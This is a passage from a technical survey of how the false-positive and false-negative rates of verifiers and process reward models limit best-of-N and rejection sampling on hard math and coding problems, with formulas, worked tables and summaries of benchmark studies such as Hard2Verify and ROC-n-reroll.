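Real scores need not behave like this. Approval rates will vary between steps, because a routine opening is much easier to judge than a counting argument. Errors on neighbouring steps are also likely to be related. A PRM that gives one step of a proof a high score may well give the next one a high score too, and an unusual method may lead it to reject several correct steps in a row. When errors cluster in this way, more correct solutions have no false alarms. Best-of-N also compares solutions without applying a threshold. One can check whether errors cluster by using a benchmark that reports both step rates and solution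 rates for the same solutions.

### Frontier models on olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is such a benchmark, with much harder problems. It contains 200 solutions to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. The solutions were written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the leading models of 2025. Most of the problems are open-ended, so the verifier often has no short final answer to check and has to judge the argument.

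Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled all 1,860 steps. Grading a solution took about 90 minutes and was followed by three rounds of review. Under the strict grading rules, a step counted as wrong if its justification was incomplete or if it relied on an earlier mistake, even if its own reasoning was valid. The annotators judged 58% of the steps correct, and the published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. For Claude Sonnet 4, only four of 72 solutions were correct throughout.

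The table shows the published results converted to approval rates. A solution counts as approved only if the verifier passes every step, so the last column is α.

| Verifier | Correct steps approved | Wrong steps approved | Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 21.3% | 85.7% | 6.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 20.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 56.3% | 97.6% | 41.1% |
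| Qwen3-8B | 93.0% | 62.4% | 97.6% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98.4% | 89.9% | 97.6% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 77.9% | 55.6% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 87.1% | 72.0% | 44.4% | 18.3% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 93.5% | 87.3% | 66.7% | 54.9% |

The last three rows are PRMs and the rest are prompted language models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is also in the PRMBench table, approves a similar share of wrong steps on these natural mistakes (72.0%) as on the ones GPT-4o planted (69.3%). The PRM rows call for some caution because their percentages are consistent with a test set that has only 18 fully correct solutions.

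The independence assumption fails for correct solutions. The average solution has about nine steps, so if Qwen3-8B approved each correct step independently 93% of the time, it would pass about half of the correct solutions of that length. It passed 97.6% of correct solutions. Most of the correct steps it rejected must therefore have been in solutions that also contained a mistake. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the same calculation predicts that 37% of correct solutions pass, and 56% did. Some of that gap could come from differences in length, since short solutions pass more easily.

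The formula's prediction is closer for wrong solutions. It predicts that 18% pass, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B approves 22%. The PRM approves 78% of wrong steps, but under the strict grading a wrong solution has about five of them on average, and rejecting any one rejects the solution. The PRM may also wrongly reject one of the solution's four correct steps.

Many of the PRM's rejections are right by accident. It rejected 78% of the wrong solutions but located the first mistake in only 28% of them. ProcessBench scores don't show this gap. Someone who had only the 28% might have guessed that α, the share of wrong solutions approved, was as high as 72%, when it was 22%. The PRM achieved this low α while also rejecting almost half of the correct solutions.

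Scores for finding the first mistake are far lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B drops from an F1 of 78.3 to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 58.0 to 2.5. Newer work hasn't closed the gap for small models. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode reached only 33.4 on Hard2Verify with the activation method. The drop can't be attributed to harder problems alone, because Hard2Verify also has stronger generators, stricter grading and solutions that are mostly proofs.

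Pandit and colleagues examined cases where ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open verifier, disagreed with the annotators. The verifier tended to accept claims with incomplete support. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro asserted a general identity after proving it for only one input, and the verifier passed the step without mentioning the gap.

### Does α rise with difficulty?

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of difficulty by keeping the verifiers and generators fixed and varying only the problems. It used 15 language models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both generator and verifier. Each verifier read a solution, wrote out some reasoning and called the solution correct or incorrect, without seeing the reference answer. The verifiers were prompted models, not PRMs, but we can calculate α and β directly from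 their verdicts.

The mathematics part has 2,347 problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty by the average pass@1 of all 15 models, estimated from 64 samples each, and sorted the problems into four equal groups. As the problems got harder, verifiers rejected a larger share of correct solutions (β), but the share of wrong solutions they accepted (α) showed no clear trend. The same held for knowledge questions and for reasoning problems in ordinary language.

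Zhou and colleagues suggest that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem the verifier's own answer is often wrong, so it rejects a correct solution for disagreeing with it. In the hard group, GPT-4o's written reasoning showed this kind of mistake in 39.1% of its wrong rejections. This would also explain why α stays steady. When a problem can have any number as its answer, two wrong answers will seldom match, so a verifier that has solved the problem wrongly will still reject most wrong solutions. It would accept a wrong solution when both models make the same mistake.

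Zhou and colleagues found an exception when they repeated the test with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their reasoning modes, in which the models think at length before answering. Both rejected fewer wrong solutions as the problems got harder, in all three subject areas, so their α rose with difficulty. Long reasoning has since become common in verifiers, so this exception may now matter more than the general pattern, although two models from one family are thin evidence.

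Other work finds that verifiers do worse on hard items but doesn't show which kind of error increases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, mainly in the training of language models by reinforcement learning. It reports that general language models lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lose about 8. These drops could come entirely from rejecting more correct answers. The benchmark behind these figures also tests systems that judge an answer against a reference, which a PRM doesn't have. The review's breakdown of errors by difficulty comes from Zhou and colleagues and covers rejections. The verifier wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

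Hard2Verify seems to suggest the opposite, since its weaker verifiers fail by approving nearly everything. But Pandit and colleagues compared strong and weak verifiers on one set of hard problems, rather than one verifier on easy and hard problems. The type of problem may matter too. On a proof problem, a verifier can't compare final answers, so it has to decide whether each step is convincing, and it may approve an argument it can't follow.

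α can be high on hard problems even if difficulty doesn't change it. Zhou and colleagues tested verifiers on mathematics problems with an average pass@1 between 10% and 30%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, levelled off at about 65%, and using a verifier that was better at solving problems hardly helped. At 65% balanced accuracy, a verifier that accepts 70% of correct solutions also accepts 40% of wrong ones.

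### Stronger generators make more convincing mistakes

The generator's strength affected α much more than difficulty did. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B, used as a verifier, rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so α rose from 32% to 83%. Difficulty can't explain this increase, because the comparison used only problems that every generator had gotten wrong at least once, with one wrong solution per problem from each.

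Weak generators often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or never state an answer. Stronger ones do this less and typically fail by overlooking a case early on, then reasoning consistently to a wrong answer, which leaves little for a verifier to notice. Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for surface errors in nearly 99,000 wrong solutions, and it found fewer in those from stronger generators. Errors in the answer key could exaggerate the effect a little, since a strong model is more likely to be right when the key is wrong, but they seem unlikely to account for a rise from 32% to 83%.

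The reasoning-mode verifiers also caught fewer mistakes from stronger generators, though their decline was milder. Hard2Verify, by Pandit and colleagues, partly supports this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators, made the mistakes that were easiest for every verifier to catch. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more solutions that were fully correct.

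On problems at the edge of a strong generator's ability, verifiers therefore reject more of the few correct solutions, because the problems are hard, and are more likely to miss mistakes in the wrong ones, because a strong model wrote them. An α measured on a weaker generator's solutions will probably be too low for these problems. Gupta and Joshi point out that during training the generator improves while the verifier often stays the same. Almost all the error rates in their review come from fixed sets of solutions, so they may not hold for the solutions the verifier eventually checks.

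### Strict verifiers, and checking compared with solving

Gupta and Joshi conclude that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting solutions, but they give one clear counterexample. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), a paper on training with unreliable rewards, estimates that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM approves only 2.0% of wrong solutions and rejects 39.2% of correct ones. A second reward model in the paper, which also scores whole solutions, approves 21.6% of wrong solutions and rejects 32.4% of correct ones.

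The paper measured the 2.0% false positive rate on GSM8K rather than on hard problems, where such a rate would be excellent. The wrong solutions were correct ones with some of the numbers changed. Changing a number often leaves a calculation that no longer adds up, a surface error that strong generators seldom make. The result shows that a verifier can be strict, but it provides very little evidence about α at the limit of a generator's ability.

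Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the generator it checks.

Judging more steps correctly than the generator gets right is a low bar for a verifier, however. A verifier that approves every step without reading it is right whenever the step is correct, so its accuracy equals the share of steps the generator got right. To beat that, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct approves 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify, yet it judges about 61% of all steps correctly, which is more than the 58% that are correct. Verification can therefore be easier than solving in this sense even when the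 verifier approves most wrong steps.

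## Why most approved solutions can be wrong when correct ones are rare

The probability that an approved solution is correct, called precision, depends on both the verifier's false positive rate (α) and the share of the generator's solutions that are correct. The same verifier can therefore be reliable on one problem and nearly useless on another.

### One verifier, three problems

Take a single problem on which the generator's pass@1 is $p$. A sampled solution is both correct and approved with probability $p(1-\beta)$, where β is the false negative rate. It is wrong but approved with probability $(1-p)\alpha$. Precision is therefore

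$$\text{precision}=\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

Suppose α is 20% and β is 10%, and the generator writes 1,000 solutions to each of three problems.

| Pass@1 | Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 82% |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 33% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 198 of 990 | 4% |

The verifier has the same error rates in every row. Precision falls because there are more wrong solutions for it to approve and fewer correct ones.

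The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an approved solution is correct are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

With these error rates, an approval always multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by the second factor, 4.5. Even odds become 4.5 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 4.5 to 99. Most approved solutions are therefore wrong whenever pass@1 is below about 18%. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on the olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify, the factor was only about 2.5.

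Using the verifier is still better than picking a solution at random. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures this benefit as "verifier gain", which is precision minus the generator's accuracy. For the three problems above, the gain is 32, 23 and 3 percentage points. On the hardest one, an approved solution is about four times as likely to be correct as a randomly picked one, but 96% of approved solutions are wrong.

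### More samples don't raise precision

Suppose the user keeps sampling until the verifier approves something. Let $q=p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha$ be the chance that it approves any one sample. The first approval could come on the first attempt, or on the second after one rejection, and so on. Adding up these cases, the chance that the first approved solution is correct is

$$p(1-\beta)\left[1+(1-q)+(1-q)^2+\dots\right]=\frac{p(1-\beta)}{q},$$

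which is the precision again. If the user gives up after N attempts, the chance of ending with a correct approved solution is the precision multiplied by $1-(1-q)^N$, the chance of getting any approval at all.

Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the same formula holds when the generator writes all N solutions first and the user picks at random from the approved ones. Best-of-N with yes-or-no scores and random tie-breaking does the same, except that it returns a rejected solution when the verifier approves none. This exception rarely matters when N is large.

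Here is what happens on the problem with a pass@1 of 1%, using the same error rates.

| Samples | Coverage | Verifier approves something | User gets a correct approved solution | User gets a wrong approved solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 21% | 0.9% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 3.9% | 86% |
| 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | 4.3% | 96% |

Going from 10 samples to 100 raises the chance that at least one solution is correct from 10% to 63%, but it barely changes the chance of returning a correct one, because the verifier also approves about 20 wrong solutions among the 100. This limit applies only to yes-or-no verdicts, since graded scores could rank the approved solutions.

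The limit matters less when N, the number of sampled solutions, is small. Iyengar shows that wrong approvals reduce the chance of success by at most N times α, where α is the probability that the verifier approves a wrong solution. With an α of 1% and five samples, the loss is at most five percentage points, so a strict verifier used on a few samples performs almost as well as one that never approves a wrong solution.

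### Why false positives do more damage than false negatives

Agrawal and colleagues state the limit as a two-part theorem about best-of-N. If the verifier approves every correct solution but also some wrong ones, accuracy approaches $p/[p+(1-p)\alpha]$ as N grows, where $p$ is the probability that a generated solution is correct and $\alpha$ is the probability that the verifier approves a wrong one. This limit is below 100%. If the verifier approves no wrong solutions and at least some correct ones, accuracy approaches 100%. The theorem assumes yes-or-no verdicts on whole solutions, independent samples from the same generator, a large N, and an approval rate that isn't vanishingly small.

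In the second case, false negatives only make the search take longer. On a problem with a pass@1 of 1%, a verifier that makes no errors needs 229 samples for a 90% chance of approving something. One that rejects half of the correct solutions needs 459, but every solution it approves is correct.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false negatives only delay convergence. That is true only if α is zero, as it should be for a formal proof checker. If a verifier approves some wrong solutions, rejecting correct ones also lowers the limit, because correct solutions then make up a smaller share of those approved. With a pass@1 of 10% and an α of 20%, the limit is 36% if the verifier approves every correct solution and 22% if it rejects half of them. The paper's best-of-N experiments add up the PRM scores behind each answer instead of using yes-or-no verdicts, so they don't test the theorem directly.

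*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that searches for olympiad proofs until a panel of verifier models accepts one. Accepting an incorrect proof therefore ends the search, but if the panel rejects a correct proof, the search continues, and the proof usually remains available for refinement or as a fallback. In an audit of 300 proofs, relaxing the acceptance threshold to 14 out of 16 raised the share of incorrect proofs accepted from about 1% to 17%. The relaxed rule accepted one extra incorrect proof for every extra correct one.

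### Unit tests as verifiers

Stroebl and colleagues used programming tasks to measure the effect of wrong approvals. Their verifiers were unit tests rather than PRMs. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and check its output. They used the original tests from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and the much fuller tests from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to decide whether a program was correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval+ task and 50 per MBPP+ task.

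One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, a small model, wrote a program that also converted those numbers to integers. The program passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed a fuller set that included decimals.

Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so those models can't match GPT-4o by resampling, however many attempts they make.

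This is compatible with Iyengar's finding, also on HumanEval+, that α *rises* with the generator's strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of tasks and the strong one 85%. With Iyengar's values of α, and tests that pass every correct program, 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though a larger fraction of them pass.

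Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong approval carries a penalty. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost a fixed number of points, and finding no passing program scored zero. Additional attempts carried no penalty. When a wrong approval lost 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. Across their experiments, the best number was often below ten, and it was zero when the penalty was high enough. With a low penalty, however, the best number was much higher for some Code Llama and Command models.

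Extra attempts can become harmful even when precision on each problem stays the same, because the mix of unsolved problems changes. The generator usually gets a solution to an easy problem approved within one or two attempts, so later approvals come mostly from hard problems, where precision is low.

The paper's theoretical model shows how quickly this can happen. It uses values estimated for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, with 58% of tasks easy and 42% hard. The generator succeeds on 87% of attempts at easy tasks and 13% at hard ones. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following figures for the first three attempts.

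| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still unapproved | Wrong share of new approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |

By the third attempt, most newly approved programs are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts.

These results could be better or worse with a PRM. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that their tests never reject a correct program, but PRMs often reject correct solutions. The effect also came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

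### Approvals that take many attempts

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics while studying how to collect solutions for training. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions per problem, and a verifier approved those whose final answer matched the reference. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an approval and a rejection. In the "3–4 attempts" group, for example, the verifier had rejected the first two solutions and approved at least one of the next two.

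Three mathematicians with doctorates checked 100 approved solutions from each group, with one mathematician per solution. They didn't know which group a solution came from. Two language models also judged 1,000 approved solutions per group. The table gives the share that each judged to be incorrect.

| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
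| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With samples of 100, the gap between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the gap between 28% and 49% is probably real. The same trend appeared in both language models' judgments, although they marked far fewer solutions wrong than the mathematicians did.

"Wrong" has a broader meaning here than in the precision formula. The verifier had already matched these solutions' final answers to the reference answers, so most of them presumably reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Others may have matched a faulty reference answer. The table therefore supports the idea that late approvals are less trustworthy, but it doesn't measure how often a PRM approves wrong answers.

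Rao and colleagues also derive the trend mathematically, assuming that α is the same for every problem and that the verifier never rejects a correct solution. If the first approval comes on attempt N, a simple estimate of the problem's approval rate is 1/N. If α is 10%, a first approval on the second attempt gives an estimated approval rate of 50%, a pass@1 of 44% and a wrong share of 11%. A first approval on the eighth attempt gives an estimated approval rate of 12.5%, a pass@1 of about 3% and a wrong share of 78%.

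This estimate is crude because an easier problem can also take eight attempts through bad luck. Rao and colleagues therefore also prove the trend by averaging over all possible values of pass@1. The expected share of approved solutions that are wrong still rises with every extra attempt.

### A PRM that says only yes or no

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) examines a setting closer to that of a PRM on hard problems. It replays stored solutions, giving each remaining problem one attempt in turn and dropping a problem once the verifier approves a solution to it. The budget averages 16 attempts per problem.

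The first test used Pythia-1.4B, a small language model with an average pass@1 of 1.3% on 128 MATH problems. The verifier was simulated, so Bae could set α exactly. The verifier approved every correct solution.

| α | Problems with a correct approved solution | Problems with a wrong approved solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.6% | 0% |
| 1% | 13.6% | 15.4% |
| 2% | 14.2% | 30.3% |
| 5% | 12.7% | 79.4% |
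| 10% | 8.4% | 91.6% |

An α of 5%, which would be excellent for a PRM on hard problems, produced about six wrong approvals for every correct one here. Even at 1%, slightly more than half of the approved solutions were wrong. The number of problems solved fell much more slowly than the share of approved solutions that were correct, so someone who looked only at the number solved would miss most of the damage.

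Bae then used a real PRM from the Qwen family to check Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to MATH500 problems that the model solves less than 30% of the time. The approval threshold was meant to let through 5% of wrong solutions. The user got a correct approved solution on 46.0% of problems and a wrong one on 38.4%. A perfect verifier would have found a correct solution on 97.7%. A stricter threshold, meant to let through 1% of wrong solutions, reduced wrong approvals to 9.7% of problems, but it also reduced correct approvals to 18.2%.

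The same PRM did much worse on hard questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. With the 5% threshold, it approved a correct solution for 4.2% of questions and a wrong one for 30.0%, while a perfect verifier would have approved a correct one for 90.0%. The PRM's scores didn't separate correct solutions from wrong ones at all on these questions.

### Shared mistakes and misleading averages

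The precision formula uses the values of $p$, α and β for a single problem. α can differ greatly between problems, because a generator often repeats the same plausible mistake. In the coloured-ball problem, solution A miscounted the ways to move the balls in a way that looked reasonable. Suppose 60% of the generator's wrong solutions make that mistake and the PRM approves it every time. Then α for this problem is at least 60%, even if the PRM's average over a benchmark is much lower. With the problem's pass@1 of 18.5%, precision can't exceed 27%. Drawing more samples mostly produces more solutions with the same approved mistake.

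Averaging α across problems hides such cases. Suppose two problems each have a pass@1 of 10% and a β of 10%, but α is 2% on the first and 38% on the second. The average α is 20%, for which the formula gives a precision of 33%. The actual precisions are 83% and 21%. With many samples, the user would usually get a correct solution to the first problem and a wrong one to the second.

Averaging over difficulty can make a verifier look better than it is. Suppose half of the problems have a pass@1 of 50% and half have a pass@1 of 1%, with an α of 20% and a β of 10% on both halves. If the generator produces the same number of solutions for each problem, 61% of all approved solutions are correct. But best-of-N returns only one solution per problem. With many samples, it is right on 82% of the easier problems and 4% of the harder ones, or 43% overall. The 61% is higher because most of the approved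 solutions come from the easier problems.

Iyengar found the same issue with averages in measurements of coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems on an average of 27% of attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have given a coverage of 96%. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Several verifiers can also make the same mistake, so extra checks help only if they don't repeat it. Iyengar found that, of 11,015 wrong solutions to MATH500 problems by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority vote over nine judge calls instead of using one raised the share of wrong solutions accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, where the judges agreed less on wrong answers, nine calls reduced wrong acceptances by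 a quarter.

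## Where best-of-N selection stops improving

If a verifier gives only yes-or-no verdicts, best-of-N accuracy can't exceed the verifier's precision. A PRM's graded scores could raise that limit, but whether they do depends on the top of the ranking, because best-of-N succeeds only if a correct solution scores higher than every wrong one.

### The best correct score against the best wrong score

In this example, a generator with a pass@1 of 1% on a problem writes 1,000 solutions, of which 10 are correct and 990 are wrong. We assume that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, and that correct solutions score higher on average. PRM scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so they can't be exactly normal, but one could first convert them to log-odds without changing their order, which is all that best-of-N uses.

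On average, the highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 990 lies about 3.2 above it. With 10 correct solutions and 990 wrong ones, the correct solutions therefore need a mean score about 1.7 standard deviations higher than that of the wrong ones for roughly even odds that the top-scoring solution is correct.

| Mean lead of correct solutions (standard deviations) | Chance that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one | Chance that best-of-1,000 returns a correct solution |
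|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 76% | 15% |
| 1.7 | 89% | 49% |
| 2.5 | 96% | 88% |

A PRM that ranks 89% of such pairs correctly sounds good, but here it picks a wrong solution about half the time.

When the two groups have equal spreads, more samples help, but slowly. If correct solutions score one standard deviation higher on average and make up exactly 1% of the samples, best-of-N is right 8% of the time with 100 samples, 15% with 1,000 and 24% with 10,000. The advantage that wrong solutions get from their greater number shrinks from 2.5 standard deviations to 1.7 and then 1.3, because the highest score in a large group rises more slowly with each extra draw than the highest score in a small one. Coverage at this pass@1 is already 63% with 100 samples and almost 100% with 1,000.

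If samples are independent, the chance that the highest-scoring solution is correct depends only on its score, and equals the share of correct solutions among all those the generator might write with that score. Best-of-N accuracy therefore can't exceed the largest such share at any score. When the scores of correct and incorrect solutions are equally spread and correct solutions score higher on average, this share approaches 100% as the score rises, so extra samples keep helping.

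### When accuracy rises and then falls

The scores of correct solutions can be more or less spread out than those of wrong ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyzed this case in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They found that average scores matter most when N is small and extreme scores matter most when N is large.

The step from one sample to two shows the first part. Let $w$ be the chance that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one. With two samples, best-of-N succeeds if both are correct, or if one is correct and gets the higher score, so its accuracy is

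$$p^2+2p(1-p)\,w.$$

This is greater than $p$ whenever $w$ is above one half. A second sample therefore helps if correct solutions usually outscore wrong ones, no matter how rare correct solutions are.

When N is very large, each group's best score lies far out in its upper tail. If the scores are normally distributed, the group with the larger standard deviation eventually has the highest score as N grows, even if its mean is lower.

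| Correct solutions' mean score | Correct solutions' spread | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Larger | Rises towards 100% |
| Higher | Smaller | Rises at first, then falls towards 0% |
| Lower | Larger | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Lower | Smaller | Falls towards 0% |

Yano and colleagues call the second pattern reward hacking. It doesn't require the normal distribution or any intent by the generator. Suppose that one attempt in 500 contains a subtle mistake that the PRM scores above every correct solution. Ten samples have only a 2% chance of including that mistake, so it hardly affects best-of-10. With 1,000 samples the chance rises to 86%, and whenever the mistake is included, best-of-1,000 returns it or another wrong solution.

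To estimate where the fall begins, Yano and colleagues use the fact that the maximum of $n$ normal draws is roughly $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. Let $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ be the mean and standard deviation of the correct solutions' scores, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ those of the wrong ones. The two maxima are equal when $\mu_c-\mu_w=(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which gives a turnover scale of

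$$n^*=e^{d^2/2},\quad\text{where}\quad d=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}.$$

With a mean lead of 1 and $\sigma_c=1$, the turnover comes at about 7 samples if $\sigma_w=1.5$ and about 3,000 if $\sigma_w=1.25$. A modest error in estimating $\sigma_w$ can therefore change the predicted turnover by a factor of hundreds.

The formula gives the point where the best wrong score catches up, which isn't necessarily where accuracy peaks. Yano and colleagues report that the two points agreed well in their simulations, but the points can be far apart. With a pass@1 of 50% and $\sigma_w=1.25$, accuracy peaks at about 74% with roughly 30 samples and falls to about 63% by 3,000.

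On hard problems, a more serious flaw in $n^*$ is that it ignores pass@1. The formula assumes $n$ correct and $n$ wrong solutions. Yano and colleagues also give a version with $np$ correct and $n(1-p)$ wrong solutions, which must be solved numerically, but they leave it out of the stopping rule they built on this theory because it barely changed their results. But in the example above, with a pass@1 of 1% and $\sigma_w=1.25$, this version has no solution, because the estimated best wrong score is higher than the estimated best correct score at every N for which the estimate makes sense.

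Accuracy still rises slightly before it falls, since the two-sample argument holds for any pass@1. But a correct solution is at most about three times as likely as a wrong one to get any given score. Since the generator's success rate is 1%, at most about 3% of the solutions at any score are correct, and best-of-N accuracy can't exceed that however many samples are drawn. The simple formula predicts that correct solutions stay ahead until about 3,000 samples, but here they are never ahead.

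### Do real scores behave this way?

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on the stored solutions from *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown and colleagues, which has 10,000 attempts for each pair of problem and generator. They used six reward models to score the attempts for 2,878 pairs in mathematics and programming. These models rate whole solutions, so the results may not carry over to PRMs.

Correct solutions had a higher mean score than wrong ones in 89% of pairings. In 71%, they also had a smaller variance, the combination that produces the rise-then-fall pattern. For instance, on MATH problems solved by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave correct solutions a mean score of 8.3 with a variance of 7.1, and gave wrong solutions a mean of 4.7 with a variance of 12.

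If scores were exactly normal, accuracy in that 71% of pairings would eventually fall towards zero. But average accuracy over all pairings was still rising at 8,192 samples. With the same Skywork model, it went from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192. It collapsed only in the subset that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, where it rose slightly from 15.7% at 32 samples before falling to 4.9% at 8,192. Reward hacking here means falling accuracy, so the collapse in that subset is much weaker evidence for the theory than a prediction made in advance would be.

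The turnover may lie beyond 8,192 samples in many of the other pairings. Variance may also be the wrong measure, because very low scores increase it but best-of-N never selects them. On MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, four of the six reward models gave wrong solutions a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. The normal distribution was also often a poor fit to the scores. For Pythia-12B's wrong solutions to MATH problems, it passed a standard goodness-of-fit test in 45% of cases with one Skywork model and 23% with another.

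Yano and colleagues prove that the upper tails decide the outcome for other families of distributions too, not just the normal. They also show that even when the chance of selecting a correct solution approaches 1 as N grows, it does so much more slowly with a verifier that makes errors than with a perfect one. The chance of failure with a perfect verifier is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks exponentially, whereas with normally distributed scores it shrinks only roughly like a power of N.

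### The slope at the strict end

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any distribution. It proves that the accuracy of best-of-N on a problem depends only on the generator's pass@1 and the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct solutions approved (1 − β) against the share of wrong ones approved (α) as the threshold loosens.

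With unlimited samples, only the start of the curve matters, where the threshold is so strict that almost nothing passes. Let $s$ be the slope there, meaning how many times likelier a correct solution is than a wrong one to pass an extremely strict threshold. For a smooth curve that starts at zero, accuracy approaches

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+(1-p)}.$$

The slope is how many times more likely a correct solution is than a wrong one to receive a top score. If pass@1 is 50%, a slope of 9 is enough for 90% accuracy. If pass@1 is 1%, the slope has to be 99 for 50% accuracy and 891 for 90% accuracy.

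The precision formula for yes-or-no verdicts is a special case. All approved solutions tie for the top score, so choosing among them at random gives a slope of (1 − β)/α, which was 4.5 for the verifier with an α of 20% and a β of 10%. The patterns that Yano and colleagues describe also fit. If scores are normally distributed and vary more among wrong solutions than correct ones, the slope at the strict end and the limiting accuracy are both zero. If the spreads are equal and correct solutions have the higher mean, the slope is infinite and accuracy approaches 100%.

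Dorner and colleagues derive the accuracy limit for rejection sampling, which draws solutions until one scores above a threshold, and show that best-of-N converges to the same limit as N grows. Rejection sampling is more accurate for a given average number of samples because it stops early when it finds a high-scoring solution.

They also prove that results from small samples can't predict results from large ones. With few samples, accuracy depends mostly on the lenient end of the curve, which shows how well the verifier throws out the worst solutions but very little about whether it can separate the best ones. Even if someone knew the exact accuracy of rejection sampling up to some budget, it could still end up at 0% or 100% with more samples. If the curve has the usual concave shape, accuracy can't fall, but it could stay where it is or rise to 100%.

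In an experiment with the small generator Qwen3-1.7B, different verifiers gave similar accuracy on one GSM8K question at first, but their accuracy diverged as the number of samples grew.

The best-of-8 tests used in most PRM papers, including the Qwen team's comparison of training labels, are a poor measure of how well a PRM handles problems the model rarely solves. If a problem has a pass@1 of 1%, eight samples contain a correct solution only 8% of the time, so that problem hardly affects the result. A correct solution becomes likely with a few hundred samples, but a PRM that does well with eight may not rank that many well.

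### How far selection falls behind coverage

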